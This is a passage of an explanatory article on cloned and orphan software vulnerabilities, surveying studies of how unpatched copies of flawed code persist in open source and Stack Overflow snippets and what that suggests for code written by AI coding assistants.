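# Unpatched copies of vulnerable code, and what they predict for AI coding assistants

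## What is a cloned vulnerability, and why does a fix miss the copies?

A cloned vulnerability is a security flaw that exists in several programs because programmers copied the code that contains it. A developer who needs a routine for reading image files will often copy one that somebody else has written, and open-source projects publish their code partly to allow this. If the routine has a flaw, every copy has it too. When the original authors find the flaw, they correct only their own file, so the copies remain vulnerable.

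Programmers call the original source of a piece of code "upstream" and the projects that copied it "downstream". An orphan vulnerability is one that survives in a copied file after the upstream project has fixed it. Much new code now comes from AI coding assistants, which use a language model to write or edit code. These models are trained on public code that includes the unpatched copies, so some researchers treat an assistant's output as another kind of copy.

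### Vulnerabilities, identifiers and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the attack must also do harm, by letting someone read or alter data they should not or by stopping the product from working. The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. It gives each one an identifier, called a CVE, so that different companies know when they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2016-9840 identifies one flaw in the compression library zlib.

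A CWE identifies a type of weakness, such as path traversal, in which a program accepts a file name from an untrusted user and lets it point outside the folder that the program is supposed to serve. CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that one CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVE records. Copying a flawed file spreads a single CVE, but programmers who have never seen each other's work can also make the same type of mistake because they learned the same careless way of doing a job. Such a habit is an insecure pattern, whether or not anyone copied it from a single source.

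A patch, or fix, is a code change that removes a vulnerability. The glossary entry *patch management* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, describes patches as often the only fully effective remedy for a software flaw. A patch can be as small as one added line, as in the example that follows.

### Four types of clone

Researchers call two similar fragments of code clones, and they usually sort clones into four types. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) warns that the definitions vary across the literature. The version here follows Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025), in *VulCoCo*. Take these two lines in the language C as the original:

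```c
char buf[64];
memcpy(buf, msg, len);
```

The first line sets aside space for 64 characters. The second copies `len` characters from an incoming message into that space. Nothing checks that `len` is 64 or less, so a longer message overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. An attacker who chooses the message carefully may be able to take over the program.

A Type 1 clone is an exact copy, apart from spacing and comments:

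```c
char buf[64];   /* user name */
memcpy( buf, msg, len );
```

In a Type 2 clone someone has also changed names, data types or fixed values:

```c
char label[64];
memcpy(label, input, n);
```

A Type 3 clone has statements added, removed or altered:

```c
char buf[64]; log_size(len);
memcpy(buf, msg, len);
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job in differently written code:

```c
char buf[64];
for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++) buf[i] = msg[i];
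```

All of these versions have the same flaw. A search for only exact copies will miss most of them, because Type 1 clones are relatively rare among clones with similar syntax, according to earlier studies cited in *Code Clone Refactoring in C# with Lambda Expressions* (2025).

A vulnerable clone is a copy, exact or altered, of code that contains a known vulnerability. Similarity alone does not make one. Bui and colleagues require that both pieces of code still have the same flaw, so a flawed function and its patched version are clones but not vulnerable clones. Their illustration is CVE-2014-9666, a flaw in font-handling code. The faulty version tested whether a table would run past the end of a file by asking if

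start + 8 × count > size.

The patch asks instead if

count > (size − start) / 8.

The two tests are nearly the same mathematically, but they can give different results in a computer, where a number has a fixed width and wraps round to zero when it grows too large. With 32-bit numbers, multiplying a count of 536,870,912 by eight gives exactly 2³², which the machine stores as zero. The faulty test then accepts a table that is far too large, while the patched test rejects it. A copy can therefore look almost identical to the safe version and still be open to attack.

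### Declared dependencies and pasted code

Programmers commonly reuse code either by copying it or by declaring a dependency. To declare a dependency, a project lists the outside code by name and version, and a package manager, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python, downloads it. A tool can then automatically compare each name and version with the published vulnerability records, warn the project's maintainers and propose the corrected version. The tool can't do this for pasted code, because pasted code has no entry in the list.

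He, Mockus and colleagues (2026), in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, write that copied code loses information a package manager makes visible: where the code came from, whether it is current, whether it has known vulnerabilities, and what its licence requires. To see how often developers record the origin themselves, they sampled 0.1% of the commits (recorded changes to a project) in World of Code, a research archive that covers nearly all public open-source software. They found 690,500 cases where a file's exact contents had already existed elsewhere. Developers left a pointer to the source in only 4.25% of these cases and recorded a version in 1.97%.

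Those two percentages are somewhat too pessimistic. The researchers classed 28.9% of the events as coincidences or machine-generated files, most of which have no upstream source to record. Excluding them could raise the share with a known source to at most about 6%. The detection program also read only part of each file, so it will have missed some references to sources. Even among third-party libraries that developers had copied whole into their own projects, where the origin matters a great deal for security, only 10.5% recorded a source and 2.3% a version.

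Dependency tools miss most copied code. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, traced copies between projects and found that dependency analysis could have discovered only 2.43% of that reuse. One copy of zlib code in PointCloudLibrary, a library for processing 3D scans, went without the fix for CVE-2016-9840 for nearly nine years, as He and colleagues report.

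Developers often copy a library because declaring it as a dependency has not worked for them. Among the few commits in which developers gave a reason, He and colleagues attributed about 70% of the copied-in libraries to an upstream project that was broken, slow or unresponsive, and only 11% to keeping the code available offline. The first reason probably makes later repair harder, since a developer who copied a library in order to change it cannot simply overwrite it with the newest upstream version. The 374 developers who answered a survey by Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, were generally unconcerned about bugs in reused code, though they were willing to use a package manager for it if one existed.

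### One flaw in three projects

Suppose an upstream project publishes this function, with the missing length check from before:

```c
void read_name(const char *msg, size_t len) {
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, msg, len);
    store(buf, len);
}
```

Developers paste it into a chat server, a photo viewer and a printer driver. The chat server and the photo viewer keep the text as it is. The printer driver's developer renames everything: `read_name` becomes `get_label`, `buf` becomes `label`, `msg` becomes `input` and `len` becomes `n`. A year later someone reports the flaw upstream. The upstream maintainers add one line before the copying step, announce the fix and obtain a CVE:

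```c
if (len > sizeof buf) return;
```

The upstream function is now safe. Nothing has happened to the other three programs.

The developer who pasted the function into the printer driver has left and never recorded where it came from. A colleague who reads the announcement searches the driver's code for `read_name`, finds nothing, and concludes that the driver is unaffected. Bui and colleagues found a similar real case in radare2, a program for analysing software. radare2 contained a renamed and reformatted copy of a function from a project called "file", with the flaw behind CVE-2015-8865 intact.

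The photo viewer's maintainers know about their copy, because a comment above it names the source. But they don't follow upstream's announcements, and the CVE record may not help them. Under the CVE Program's rules, products that are vulnerable because they share code get a single CVE, and its record needs to name at least one affected product. If the record names only the upstream project, a search for the photo viewer by name won't find it.

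The chat server's maintainers know about the copy and read the announcement. Their copy stays vulnerable until they insert the line by hand, check that nothing else breaks and release a new version. The other two copies stay vulnerable even after that release.

So a fix reaches a copy only if someone knows the copy exists, learns of the fix, and applies it. Roy and Cordy (2007) wrote in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* that anyone who finds a bug in one fragment should investigate all the similar ones. This is laborious but feasible inside a single company's code. Across open source, upstream developers usually don't know who copied their function, and when a fourth project copies it from the photo viewer, the same conditions apply to that copy.

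When a project declares a dependency, its dependency list shows that the code is present and a tool can report the fix, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply it. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which 81.5% of the systems studied kept outdated, vulnerable dependencies. Any comparison between copied and declared code should therefore recognize that neither is patched reliably, and that neglect accounts for part of the delay in both.

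### How an AI coding assistant produces code

AI coding assistants range from tools that complete a line to agents that build whole programs. All of them rely on a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. The model learns to do this from its training corpus, a large collection of code and ordinary writing. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next piece more probable. In symbols, training lowers the total of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole corpus, where xₜ is the piece of text at position t.

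That formula has no term for security. If a corpus contains `read_name` many times without the length check and a few times with it, then, other things being equal, training will make `memcpy` the likelier continuation after `char buf[64];`. Unpatched copies could matter simply because they are numerous, although the people who assemble corpora remove many duplicates. Later training, for instance on human ratings or on whether the code passes tests, can make safer code more likely, as can a request that mentions security.

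Nothing new entered the training corpus after a date called the training cutoff, so a patch that upstream publishes later cannot have affected the model's weights. An assistant may still find the patch by searching the web or reading the project's files.

The weights also hold no list of sources. Training sets each weight through a vast number of small adjustments made on text from many places, so an assistant that writes a flawed function cannot trace it to a particular file in the corpus. Outsiders often cannot even tell whether a given piece of code, flawed or fixed, was in the corpus. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) examines methods for inferring this from a model's behaviour and tests them on Type 1 to Type 3 clones as well as on original code.

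### Model output as a supply chain

A software supply chain is the network of projects through which code reaches a finished program. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) adopts three types of supply chain from earlier work and adds model output as Type IV.

| Type | What passes from one project to another | Trace in the new project | How a correction can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
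| I | A declared dependency | Name and version | A tool proposes an update |
| II | Copied code | Usually none | Someone edits the copy |
| III | Knowledge that a developer carries | None | The developer learns better and rewrites the code |
| IV | Code that a model writes | None that leads back to the training corpus | Someone edits the code |

Each type of reuse has different risks. A project with a declared dependency can suffer if the upstream maintainers neglect the code or change it so aggressively that the project stops working. Pasting the code into the project prevents unwanted changes, but the project no longer benefits from upstream maintenance. Developers who apply knowledge from earlier jobs can also repeat bad habits, even if they copy no code.

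Jahanshahi and Mockus consider model output most similar to pasted code. They say a model in effect copies its training code, bugs included, "in a way that obfuscates the origin". If they are right, fixes are even less likely to reach this code than ordinary copies, because a developer who accepts an assistant's suggestion never knew where it came from, while the printer driver's developer at least knew the function's source when pasting it.

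This is a hypothesis, and according to the same paper, nobody had directly validated the link between flaws in training data and flaws in output. Model output is also arguably closer to the knowledge developers carry than to copied code. An assistant might reproduce one flawed function so closely that the upstream patch would fit it, which would make the result a vulnerable clone in the full sense. Or it might omit a length check because a lot of C code omits it. The result would then be an insecure pattern with no single original, so no upstream patch could have reached it. The comparison with copied code holds only if the flawed version is in the training data, the model writes it instead of the fixed one, and the code stays in place after a fix exists.

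## How many copies stay vulnerable after the original is fixed?

Most copies of vulnerable files in public repositories appear to stay vulnerable, but the share depends heavily on which copies a researcher counts. Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023), in *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain*, traced more than three million such files and found that 94% had not changed since someone copied them. In 2026, He et al. counted a much smaller set and found that at least 47% had received the upstream fix. Neither team tested whether an attacker could exploit the copies, and many of the three million are in projects that nobody maintains.

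### Searches of Linux distributions

A Linux distribution is an operating system assembled from thousands of separately written programs, many of which contain pasted code. *ReDeBug* (Jang, Woo and Brumley, 2012) collected 376 security patches from two distributions, Debian and Ubuntu, and reconstructed the code that each patch had replaced. It then searched for that older code in 2.1 billion lines from several releases of both distributions, the Linux kernel, and the C and C++ projects on SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software. The search ignored spacing and comments but otherwise required an exact match.

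The researchers found 15,546 unpatched copies, about two thirds of them on SourceForge. They did not count patched copies, so the total doesn't show what share stayed vulnerable. It also includes some copies twice, because they searched an older and a newer release of each distribution. The older releases contained 1,838 unpatched copies of flaws that had a patch before 2011, and 1,379 of those copies, or three quarters, were still in the newer releases.

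One of the flaws, in the audio library libvorbis, let an attacker crash or take over a program with a malicious sound file. More than 800 days after the patch came out, 93 packages still had the flawed code, including the media player MPlayer.

Some of the 15,546 copies were harmless. The maintainer of ircd-ratbox, a chat server, had blocked the same attack with a check elsewhere in the code. Other packages include an old copy of a library but normally use the operating system's version instead. Jang and colleagues reported the 1,532 copies in Debian's newer release to its security team and to the packages' developers, who had confirmed 145 as real bugs by the time the article appeared. The true number is probably higher, because a developer's failure to reply doesn't mean the copy is safe.

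In *Software systems at risk*, Kim and Lee (2018) used a tool that also recognises copies with common alterations, such as the renamed function in the printer driver. They found vulnerable clones in the Apache HTTPD web server and in an Android smartphone, so the problem is not limited to obscure packages. Estimating what share of copies ever gets fixed requires a different study design that tracks repaired copies as well as unrepaired ones.

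### Four vulnerabilities across open source

Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (2022), did this for four vulnerabilities with the World of Code archive. For each flaw they listed the versions of the file from before the fix and the versions from after it. They then found every project that had ever contained a vulnerable version and checked what it contained now. One of the four flaws was in a package for the xz compression format. The other three were in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, and libpng, which reads PNG images:

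| Vulnerability | Upstream fix | Still vulnerable | Fixed | Changed, effect unknown | File removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2014-0160 (OpenSSL, "Heartbleed") | April 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 | not listed |
| CVE-2017-12652 (libpng) | August 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 | 28,376 |
| CVE-2021-3449 (OpenSSL) | March 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 | 253 |

Heartbleed, which let attackers read private data from a server's memory, made headlines around the world. About 90% of the projects in its row had the fix. The libpng flaw is far less famous, although the US National Vulnerability Database rates it critical. More than three years after its fix, 56% of the projects still had a vulnerable version. Publicity probably explains part of the difference. The low number of fixes for the 2021 OpenSSL flaw is harder to interpret because the researchers counted soon after the upstream project published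 the patch.

These counts include forks, copies of a whole repository and its history. Developers often make a fork only to propose a change and then abandon it. When Reid and colleagues merged related repositories, the number of projects with the 2021 OpenSSL flaw fell from 1,614 to 132. About half of the 132 had been active in the previous 18 months, and ten had more than a thousand stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Of the 121 projects that still had Heartbleed, 113 had shown no activity since before the fix.

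The "unknown" column contains files that someone had changed into a version that matched neither list. The researchers opened ten of the 20,274 libpng files in this group and found that eight were safe and two were still vulnerable. Ten files are too few to estimate how much of the group is safe. Excluding removed files, the fixed share for libpng could be anywhere from 0.5%, if none of the unknown changes removed the flaw, to 25%, if all of them did.

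The researchers also offered a patch to the maintainers of 82 active, independent projects with the libpng flaw. Within two weeks seven had accepted it and one had updated to a newer libpng. Two chose to keep the vulnerable code, and the other 72 did not reply. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for reporting vulnerable dependencies, had not flagged the libpng copy in any of these projects that were on GitHub.

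### Three million copied files

In 2023 Reid and colleagues, a partly different team, widened the search from four vulnerabilities to 3,615. They started from CVEfixes, a dataset that links CVEs to the commits that fixed them, and kept the vulnerabilities whose fix changed a single source file. For each one they collected every version of the file, treating those from before the fix as vulnerable and those from the fix onwards as safe.

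They then computed a hash of each version, a short fingerprint of a file's contents that is always the same for identical files. This let them look up each version across 173 million repositories without comparing the text itself. They excluded most forks but kept those that had developed into projects of their own.

Developers had copied 3,014 of the 3,615 vulnerable files, producing 3,044,644 copies in 719,131 projects. Of these copies, 95% shared folder paths with the original, which suggests that people usually copied a whole library. The total depends heavily on a few popular files, since 380 of the vulnerabilities had more than a thousand copies each while 305 had only one.

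The researchers put each copy into one of three categories:

- **Fixed:** the project later replaced the vulnerable file with one of upstream's safe versions.
- **Unfixed:** the project only ever contained vulnerable versions.
- **Unknown:** someone changed the file into a version that upstream never had.

A file counts as "unknown" if its maintainer inserted the missing length check by hand alongside other local changes, or if the maintainer only corrected the spelling of a comment. The printer driver's renamed copy would not appear in the count, because its hash never matched an upstream version.

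The team classed 100,889 copies (3.3%) as fixed, 68,760 (2.3%) as unknown and 2,875,018 (94.4%) as unfixed. The paper's conclusion gives the fixed share as 1.3%, but these counts work out to 3.3%. The share would be 5.6% if every unknown change was a fix, 5.1% if eight in ten were, as in the small libpng sample, and 3.4% if the unknown copies were left out. Treating the unknown copies differently therefore hardly changes the result, unlike in the libpng case.

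Other choices in the design probably matter more, and several of them make the record look worse than it was:

- The researchers left out files that a project had since removed. Deleting a vulnerable file is an effective repair, and a quarter of the projects in the libpng count had done it.
- They usually had no date for when a flaw first appeared, so they treated all earlier versions as vulnerable, including some from before the flaw existed. Such a copy may never have needed a fix.
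- Their copy of World of Code dates from October and November 2021, while their list of vulnerabilities runs to November 2022. Two flaws in Moment.js, a JavaScript library for handling dates, have 2022 identifiers and more than 17,000 copies each. Projects in the archive could hardly have adopted fixes that upstream had not yet published.

The search also covered only a small fraction of the more than 200,000 vulnerabilities in the national database, and it found only exact copies of whole files. These omissions make the total of three million too low, but they don't show whether 3.3% is too low or too high.

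Roughly one in six of the copies was installed by npm rather than pasted by a developer. JavaScript accounted for 24% of all copies, and about two thirds of the JavaScript files were in folders that npm had filled automatically and developers had then saved into the repository. Many of these projects probably also list the dependency by name, in which case a tool could have warned them.

### How long repairs took, and who made them

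Reid and colleagues measured repair time from the upstream fix, or from the day of copying if that came later. Half of the repaired copies were fixed within 80 days, and 15% within a day, which may reflect automatic updates. A quarter took more than 560 days, and the mean was 459 days. These figures cover only the 3.3% of copies that had been repaired when the researchers looked, so 80 days is not the typical life of a vulnerable copy.

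Popular projects took longer to repair vulnerable copies, although the researchers had expected them to be faster. In projects with at least 100 stars, half of the repairs took more than three years. This may be partly because popular projects were active for longer. Their median was 64 months, compared with one month for the whole set, which is too short to record a slow repair.

Overall, 3.7% of projects had fixed at least one of their vulnerable copies. Larger, more active and longer-lived projects were more likely to fix them, though even the largest left most of theirs unfixed. Projects written mainly in Rust had fixed 35% of their copies and those in Go 17%, compared with 4% for C and C++ and under 2% for JavaScript.

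Telling maintainers about the flaw helped in some cases. The team wrote to popular projects that published a security contact and still had the vulnerable file. Two thirds replied, and within a month half of the projects had updated the library or removed the file. That is a much better response than the libpng maintainers gave, but projects that publish a security contact have already shown that they take such reports seriously. Bui and colleagues got a result in between when they submitted 400 patches for vulnerable clones to 284 projects and maintainers merged 75.

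### Counts from 2025 and 2026

He and colleagues also used World of Code but reached a very different result:

| | Reid and colleagues (2023) | He and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions treated as vulnerable | Every version before the fix | The version just before the fix |
| What they counted | Copied files | Commits that copied a vulnerable file |
| Number | 3,044,644 | 17,314 |
| Adopted upstream's fixed version | 3.3% | 47.3% |
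| Changed the vulnerable file in any way | 5.6% | 83.7% |
| Median time to repair, where someone made one | Under 80 days | 640 days |

The choice of starting version is probably the main reason for the gap. A project that contains the last version before a fix either copied it fairly recently or had been updating its copy, so somebody was likely still working on the project. Projects with much older versions are more likely to have copied the file once and never updated it. If this is right, the 2026 figures describe maintained copies, while the 2023 figures describe all public copies, including abandoned ones.

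The true repair rate in the newer set is between 47% and 84%. The lower figure misses patches that maintainers applied by hand, and the higher one counts any later edit, including those unrelated to security. The long median delay is less surprising given that He and colleagues always measured from the upstream fix and counted any edit to the vulnerable file as the end of the delay.

Libraries that developers had copied whole accounted for 88% of the vulnerable copies, and 44% of these received the exact fix. Among copies in projects that regularly import upstream changes, 71% received it. He and colleagues also identified 65 probable cases in projects that distributions package. None had adopted the exact fix, and only seven had a plausible replacement for it.

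Copies can also be out of date from the start. In a separate sample of all kinds of copied files, He and colleagues found that the median file was at least 155 days old when someone copied it, and 38.5% were more than a year old. An old file may still be the current version, but a developer who copies one can import a flaw already fixed upstream.

In the largest recent search, *Did You Forkget It?* (2025), Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues started from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities and used Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, to find forks that had inherited them. They found 2.2 million forks that had added commits of their own while apparently vulnerable. In 1.7 million of these, or 77.7%, the latest version of at least one branch still lacked a known fix.

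Only 1,364 of the 1.7 million forks had more than 100 stars and more than 10 forks of their own. The researchers narrowed these down to active projects with serious flaws and checked 195 cases by hand. The fix was missing in 135 of them, or 69%. In the other 60, the fork's maintainers had solved the problem in a way the search didn't recognise. Two forks supplied more than half the cases, and excluding them lowers the share without the fix to 60%. Maintainers replied about 13 cases and confirmed nine.

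The 69% can't be generalized to all 1.7 million forks, because the checked cases came from a small, popular and active group. The maintainers of Sony's version of the Linux kernel for its Xperia phones fixed two flaws within days. Most of the other maintainers who replied accepted that their fork was vulnerable but said they lacked the people to keep up with upstream.

### One flaw in Adobe Reader and Flash

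A company can leave one copy of its own code vulnerable for longer than another, even when it knows about both. Dumitraș's *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching* describes CVE-2011-0611, a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player that also affected Adobe Reader, because Reader included a library for playing Flash content inside PDF files.

Adobe updated the two products separately. Flash users began to receive the patch three days after the flaw became public, but installation soon slowed, and a second wave that began around day 43 also faded. Reader users began to receive theirs after nine days, and it took 152 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers. Attackers used both Flash files and PDFs to exploit the flaw in 2011. A user who had updated only one program could easily have believed that the computer was safe.

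The example comes from a study of 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. When several programs shared a flaw, the median gap between their patches was 11 days and the longest was 118. Dumitraș and colleagues also found forgotten second installations, such as an old version of Reader that a printer's installation disc had added so people could read the manual.

Adobe had built the same library into two products, so this case doesn't show how often code pasted by strangers stays vulnerable. It does show a delay that counts of repositories leave out, because a fix in the source code protects users only once they install the new version. GDAL, a library for geographic data, updated its copy of the image library LibTIFF three days after a security fix. According to He and colleagues, the update then took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend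 on GDAL.

### Abandoned projects and code that never runs

The count of three million vulnerable files overstates how many programs an attacker can break into, because many of the projects that contain them are probably coursework, experiments or personal backups that nobody runs. The median project in the 2023 count by Reid and colleagues had seven commits and one author. Of the projects on GitHub, 83% had no stars. Only 2,021 of the 719,131 projects had 100 stars or more.

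A maintained project can also contain a vulnerable file that does no harm, because the program never calls the flawed function or because it checks the input first. Reid and colleagues and Lefeuvre and colleagues measured how often a known fix is missing, but neither group tested how many of the unfixed copies are harmless in this way. The share of copies that an attacker could exploit must therefore be lower than their figures.

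Abandonment doesn't fully explain why copies stay vulnerable. The 2,021 popular projects averaged 6.3 copied vulnerable files, compared with 4.2 for the average project, and were slow to repair them. An abandoned copy also remains public, so it can still end up in other projects or in a training corpus.

### Is copied code worse than other code?

Programmers have long regarded copying code as bad practice. Rahman, Bird and Devanbu (2011), in *Clones*, tested this belief on four open-source C programs: the Apache web server, the image editor Gimp, the email program Evolution and the file manager Nautilus. They ran a clone detector on monthly snapshots of each program, identified the lines that developers had changed to fix reported bugs, and compared the share of cloned code in those lines with its share in the whole program.

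Cloned code was less common in the buggy lines than in the code as a whole. In a typical month, clones made up 12.4% of Gimp but 5.6% of the lines that needed fixing, and the figures for Apache were 6.9% and zero. At least 80% of bugs in three of the programs, and close to 80% in Gimp, involved no cloned code. One possible reason is that programmers tend to copy code that already works well.

This is good evidence against treating code as suspect just because someone copied it. It doesn't contradict the counts of unpatched copies, which start from a flaw that someone has already found. Each flaw could survive for years in the copies even if cloned code contained fewer flaws than other code. Rahman and colleagues also studied clones inside a single program, where the same developers can find and correct every copy. They counted a line as buggy only if someone had changed it to fix a bug, so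 a flawed copy that everyone overlooked would have counted as clean.

Mondal, Roy and Schneider, in *Bug Propagation through Code Cloning* (2017), measured how often copying spreads a bug within four Java programs. They looked for pairs of clones that had received the same bug fix in the same commit, where at least one of the two had not changed since the pair was created. The bug in such a pair must already have been there when the code was copied. Among clones that had received any bug fix, 4.8% of Type 1, 12.8% of Type 2 and 16.2% of Type 3 clones met this test. The highest rate in any one program was 33%, or four clones out of twelve.

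The low figure for exact copies is compatible with the three million exact copies of vulnerable files because the two studies started from different samples. Mondal and colleagues started with clones and counted how many had a bug in common, while Reid and colleagues started with flawed files, so nearly every exact copy had the flaw by definition. Mondal and colleagues also counted a pair only if developers had repaired both clones together. This excluded pairs where developers fixed one clone and forgot the other, so the percentages don't measure how many copies stayed unpatched.

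## What happens to pasted Stack Overflow code when the answer is corrected?

Developers almost never update code they pasted from Stack Overflow when someone corrects the original answer. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site where programmers post short pieces of code, called snippets. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) searched 11,479 popular projects for pasted snippets and found none that a developer had updated to a later version from the site. But only a few of the updates that the projects missed were confirmed security fixes.

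Pasted snippets resemble the output of an AI coding assistant more closely than copied files do. A copied library has a name and a version number, and its files often stay identical to the originals. A snippet averages about 12 lines, and developers often adapt it. They also often don't record where it came from. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 122 Stack Overflow users in which about half had copied code without crediting the post. Snippets have no CVEs, and Jallow and colleagues knew of no tool that tells developers when a snippet they pasted has changed on Stack Overflow. Unlike an assistant's output, though, a snippet has a public page where other people can point out a flaw and fix it.

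### How an answer changes: the XML flaw in Apache Lucene-Solr

Users can comment on a Stack Overflow answer, and its author or other members can edit it. The site saves each edit as a new version, with the date, the editor's name and an optional explanation. The page shows only the latest version. A developer who pasted an earlier one gets no notice of the edit and has to return to the page to find it.

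Jallow and colleagues illustrate this with an answer about formatting XML (a text format for structured data) in Java. An XML document can contain instructions to load another file or web address. If the program reading the document follows them, an attacker who supplies the document may be able to read confidential files or make the server send requests to other machines. The answer's code did not block such instructions.

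| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | A user posts the answer |
| 23 February 2011 | An edit creates version 3, which still has the flaw |
| 25 January 2012 | A developer adds the code to Apache Lucene-Solr, a search engine |
| Almost ten years after version 3 | A commenter points out the flaw and links to an explanation |
| 19 March 2021 | Version 4 fixes it |

Lucene-Solr and another project, Apache Chemistry, still contained version 3 when the researchers checked. Nobody had posted a warning when the developer copied the code in 2012, so reading the comments would not have helped. The developer would have had to keep checking the page for nine years. The researchers identified the type of weakness but did not report testing whether an attacker could exploit it in either project. That would depend on whether the project ever passes XML from an outsider to the pasted code.

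### 1.5 million snippets and 11,479 projects

To find out how common this is, Jallow and colleagues collected 1.5 million snippets in Java, C, Python and JavaScript that had at least ten lines and had changed at least once. These snippets had 3.5 million versions in total. They also chose 11,479 popular GitHub projects, leaving out forks, retired projects and teaching material.

Clone-detection programs searched the projects' current files for every version of every snippet, then searched the history of the files that matched. They could detect slightly altered copies in Java and C, but only exact copies in Python and JavaScript. The search took about 17 weeks on four large servers.

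The same code often appears in several answers, so the researchers had to decide which one a developer had probably used. They ruled out snippets that were newer than the code in the project. Among the rest, they preferred the closest match, then answers over questions, then more popular posts. They tested these rules on 315 passages where the developer had named the source, and the rules led to a named post in 304. Some matches without a named source may still be wrong, since a developer and a Stack Overflow user can both copy from the same tutorial.

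The researchers found 4,755 snippet versions in 2,824 projects. Of these versions, 2,405 (51%) were out of date, and they appeared in 2,109 projects, almost one in five of those searched. None of the snippets had been changed to match a different Stack Overflow version after being pasted.

In 47% of vulnerable copies, He and colleagues found upstream's exact fix. The two results are not fully comparable, because Jallow and colleagues could recognise an update only if the developer had pasted in a newer version from Stack Overflow. If a developer had rewritten the faulty lines themselves, the result might have matched no version and so been left out of the count. The result from Jallow and colleagues shows that developers don't follow edits to the answers they copy, but some may have repaired the code in other ways.

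### How many of the missed edits were security fixes?

Most edits to an answer are minor. To find the ones that mattered for security, Jallow and colleagues searched for security-related keywords in the comments and edit messages of the 2,290 posts that the outdated snippets came from. Two researchers checked the 505 matching posts by hand and found 26 with a fix that at least one project lacked. In the rest, either the edit was unrelated to security or the project had pasted a version that was already fixed.

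The 26 fixes were missing from 43 projects, or 2% of those with outdated code. Some of the fixes were for ordinary bugs; the paper's tables list a CWE for only 19 of the 26 posts. According to the paper's text, 38 of the 43 projects had copied a security weakness, but its list of the projects shows 27.

It would be reasonable to conclude that ignoring edits on Stack Overflow is usually harmless. That is probably true of the edits that the researchers examined, but there are several reasons to think that many more than 43 projects contain flawed snippets:

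- **Manual checking limited the search.** The researchers couldn't read every possible match, so they kept only one post for each passage of code. In 1,112 passages this meant discarding a post that may have contained a security fix in favour of one that didn't. The keyword search seems to have missed much less: when the researchers read the other 1,785 posts, they found only four with security-related edits.
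- **Short snippets were left out.** The median snippet on the site has only about five lines, so the ten-line minimum excluded more than half of them.
- **Many flawed answers never get a fix.** A project can miss a correction only if somebody has made one.

Pasted code probably stays vulnerable mainly because many flawed answers are never corrected. *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used an automatic scanner to check 646,716 snippets and found weaknesses in 11,748. Nobody had ever revised 69% of these. In one case a commenter warned that the code would cause buffer overflows, "a very serious security vulnerability", but nobody changed the answer.

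*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) found a similar pattern across the whole site. About 3.1 million posts had a comment related to security, but only 98,139 of them (3%) also had an edit whose message mentioned security. The true share of corrected posts could be higher, because most edits have no message and the program that classified the comments probably flagged many that were unrelated to security.

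### How long warnings and corrections took

For 29 cases in which a project had copied a flawed snippet and a commenter had pointed out the flaw, Jallow and colleagues worked out how long each step took:

| Interval | Cases | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Longest (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From posting to the first warning | 29 | 1,394 | 1,394 | 3,639 |
| From a project copying the code to the warning | 17 | 815 | 1,060 | 3,303 |
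| From the warning to a project copying the code | 12 | 224 | 495 | 1,221 |
| From the warning to the correction | 29 | 20 | 296 | 1,516 |

When a developer copied the code before anyone had warned about it, the warning came an average of 1,060 days later. The correction came an average of 296 days after the warning. Half of the corrections came within 20 days, but a few very slow ones raised the average. The samples are small, and the 1,060-day figure has a margin of error of about 500 days. Still, most of the delay seems to come before anyone publicly points out the flaw, when an alert system would have nothing to report.

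In the other 12 cases, the warning was already on the page when the developer copied the code. For example, a commenter pointed out a buffer overflow in a C snippet on 16 October 2011, and nine days later a developer added the snippet to the STATSD-C project. The answer's author fixed the overflow the following February, but the project kept the old version.

Thirteen of the 43 projects had credited the Stack Overflow post in their code and still missed the fix. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, 33 projects fixed the code, three said they were no longer maintained, and seven didn't reply. The maintainers had apparently been unaware of the fixes rather than unwilling to apply them.

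Posting warnings on Stack Overflow itself would be harder on a large scale. Jallow and Bugiel decided against it for the flawed snippets they found. Their scanners could detect a weakness but could not explain it or supply a fix, and some users had posted vulnerable code on purpose to ask about it. A warning would also reach only people who visited the page, so it would probably miss most of those who had already copied the code.

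### Vulnerable C++ answers

Verdi and colleagues looked for flawed code themselves instead of waiting for someone on Stack Overflow to correct it. They started with 72,483 C++ snippets from 1,325 answers that developers had linked to in GitHub files. They merged exact duplicates and reviewed the remaining 2,056 snippets by hand, which took 868 hours.

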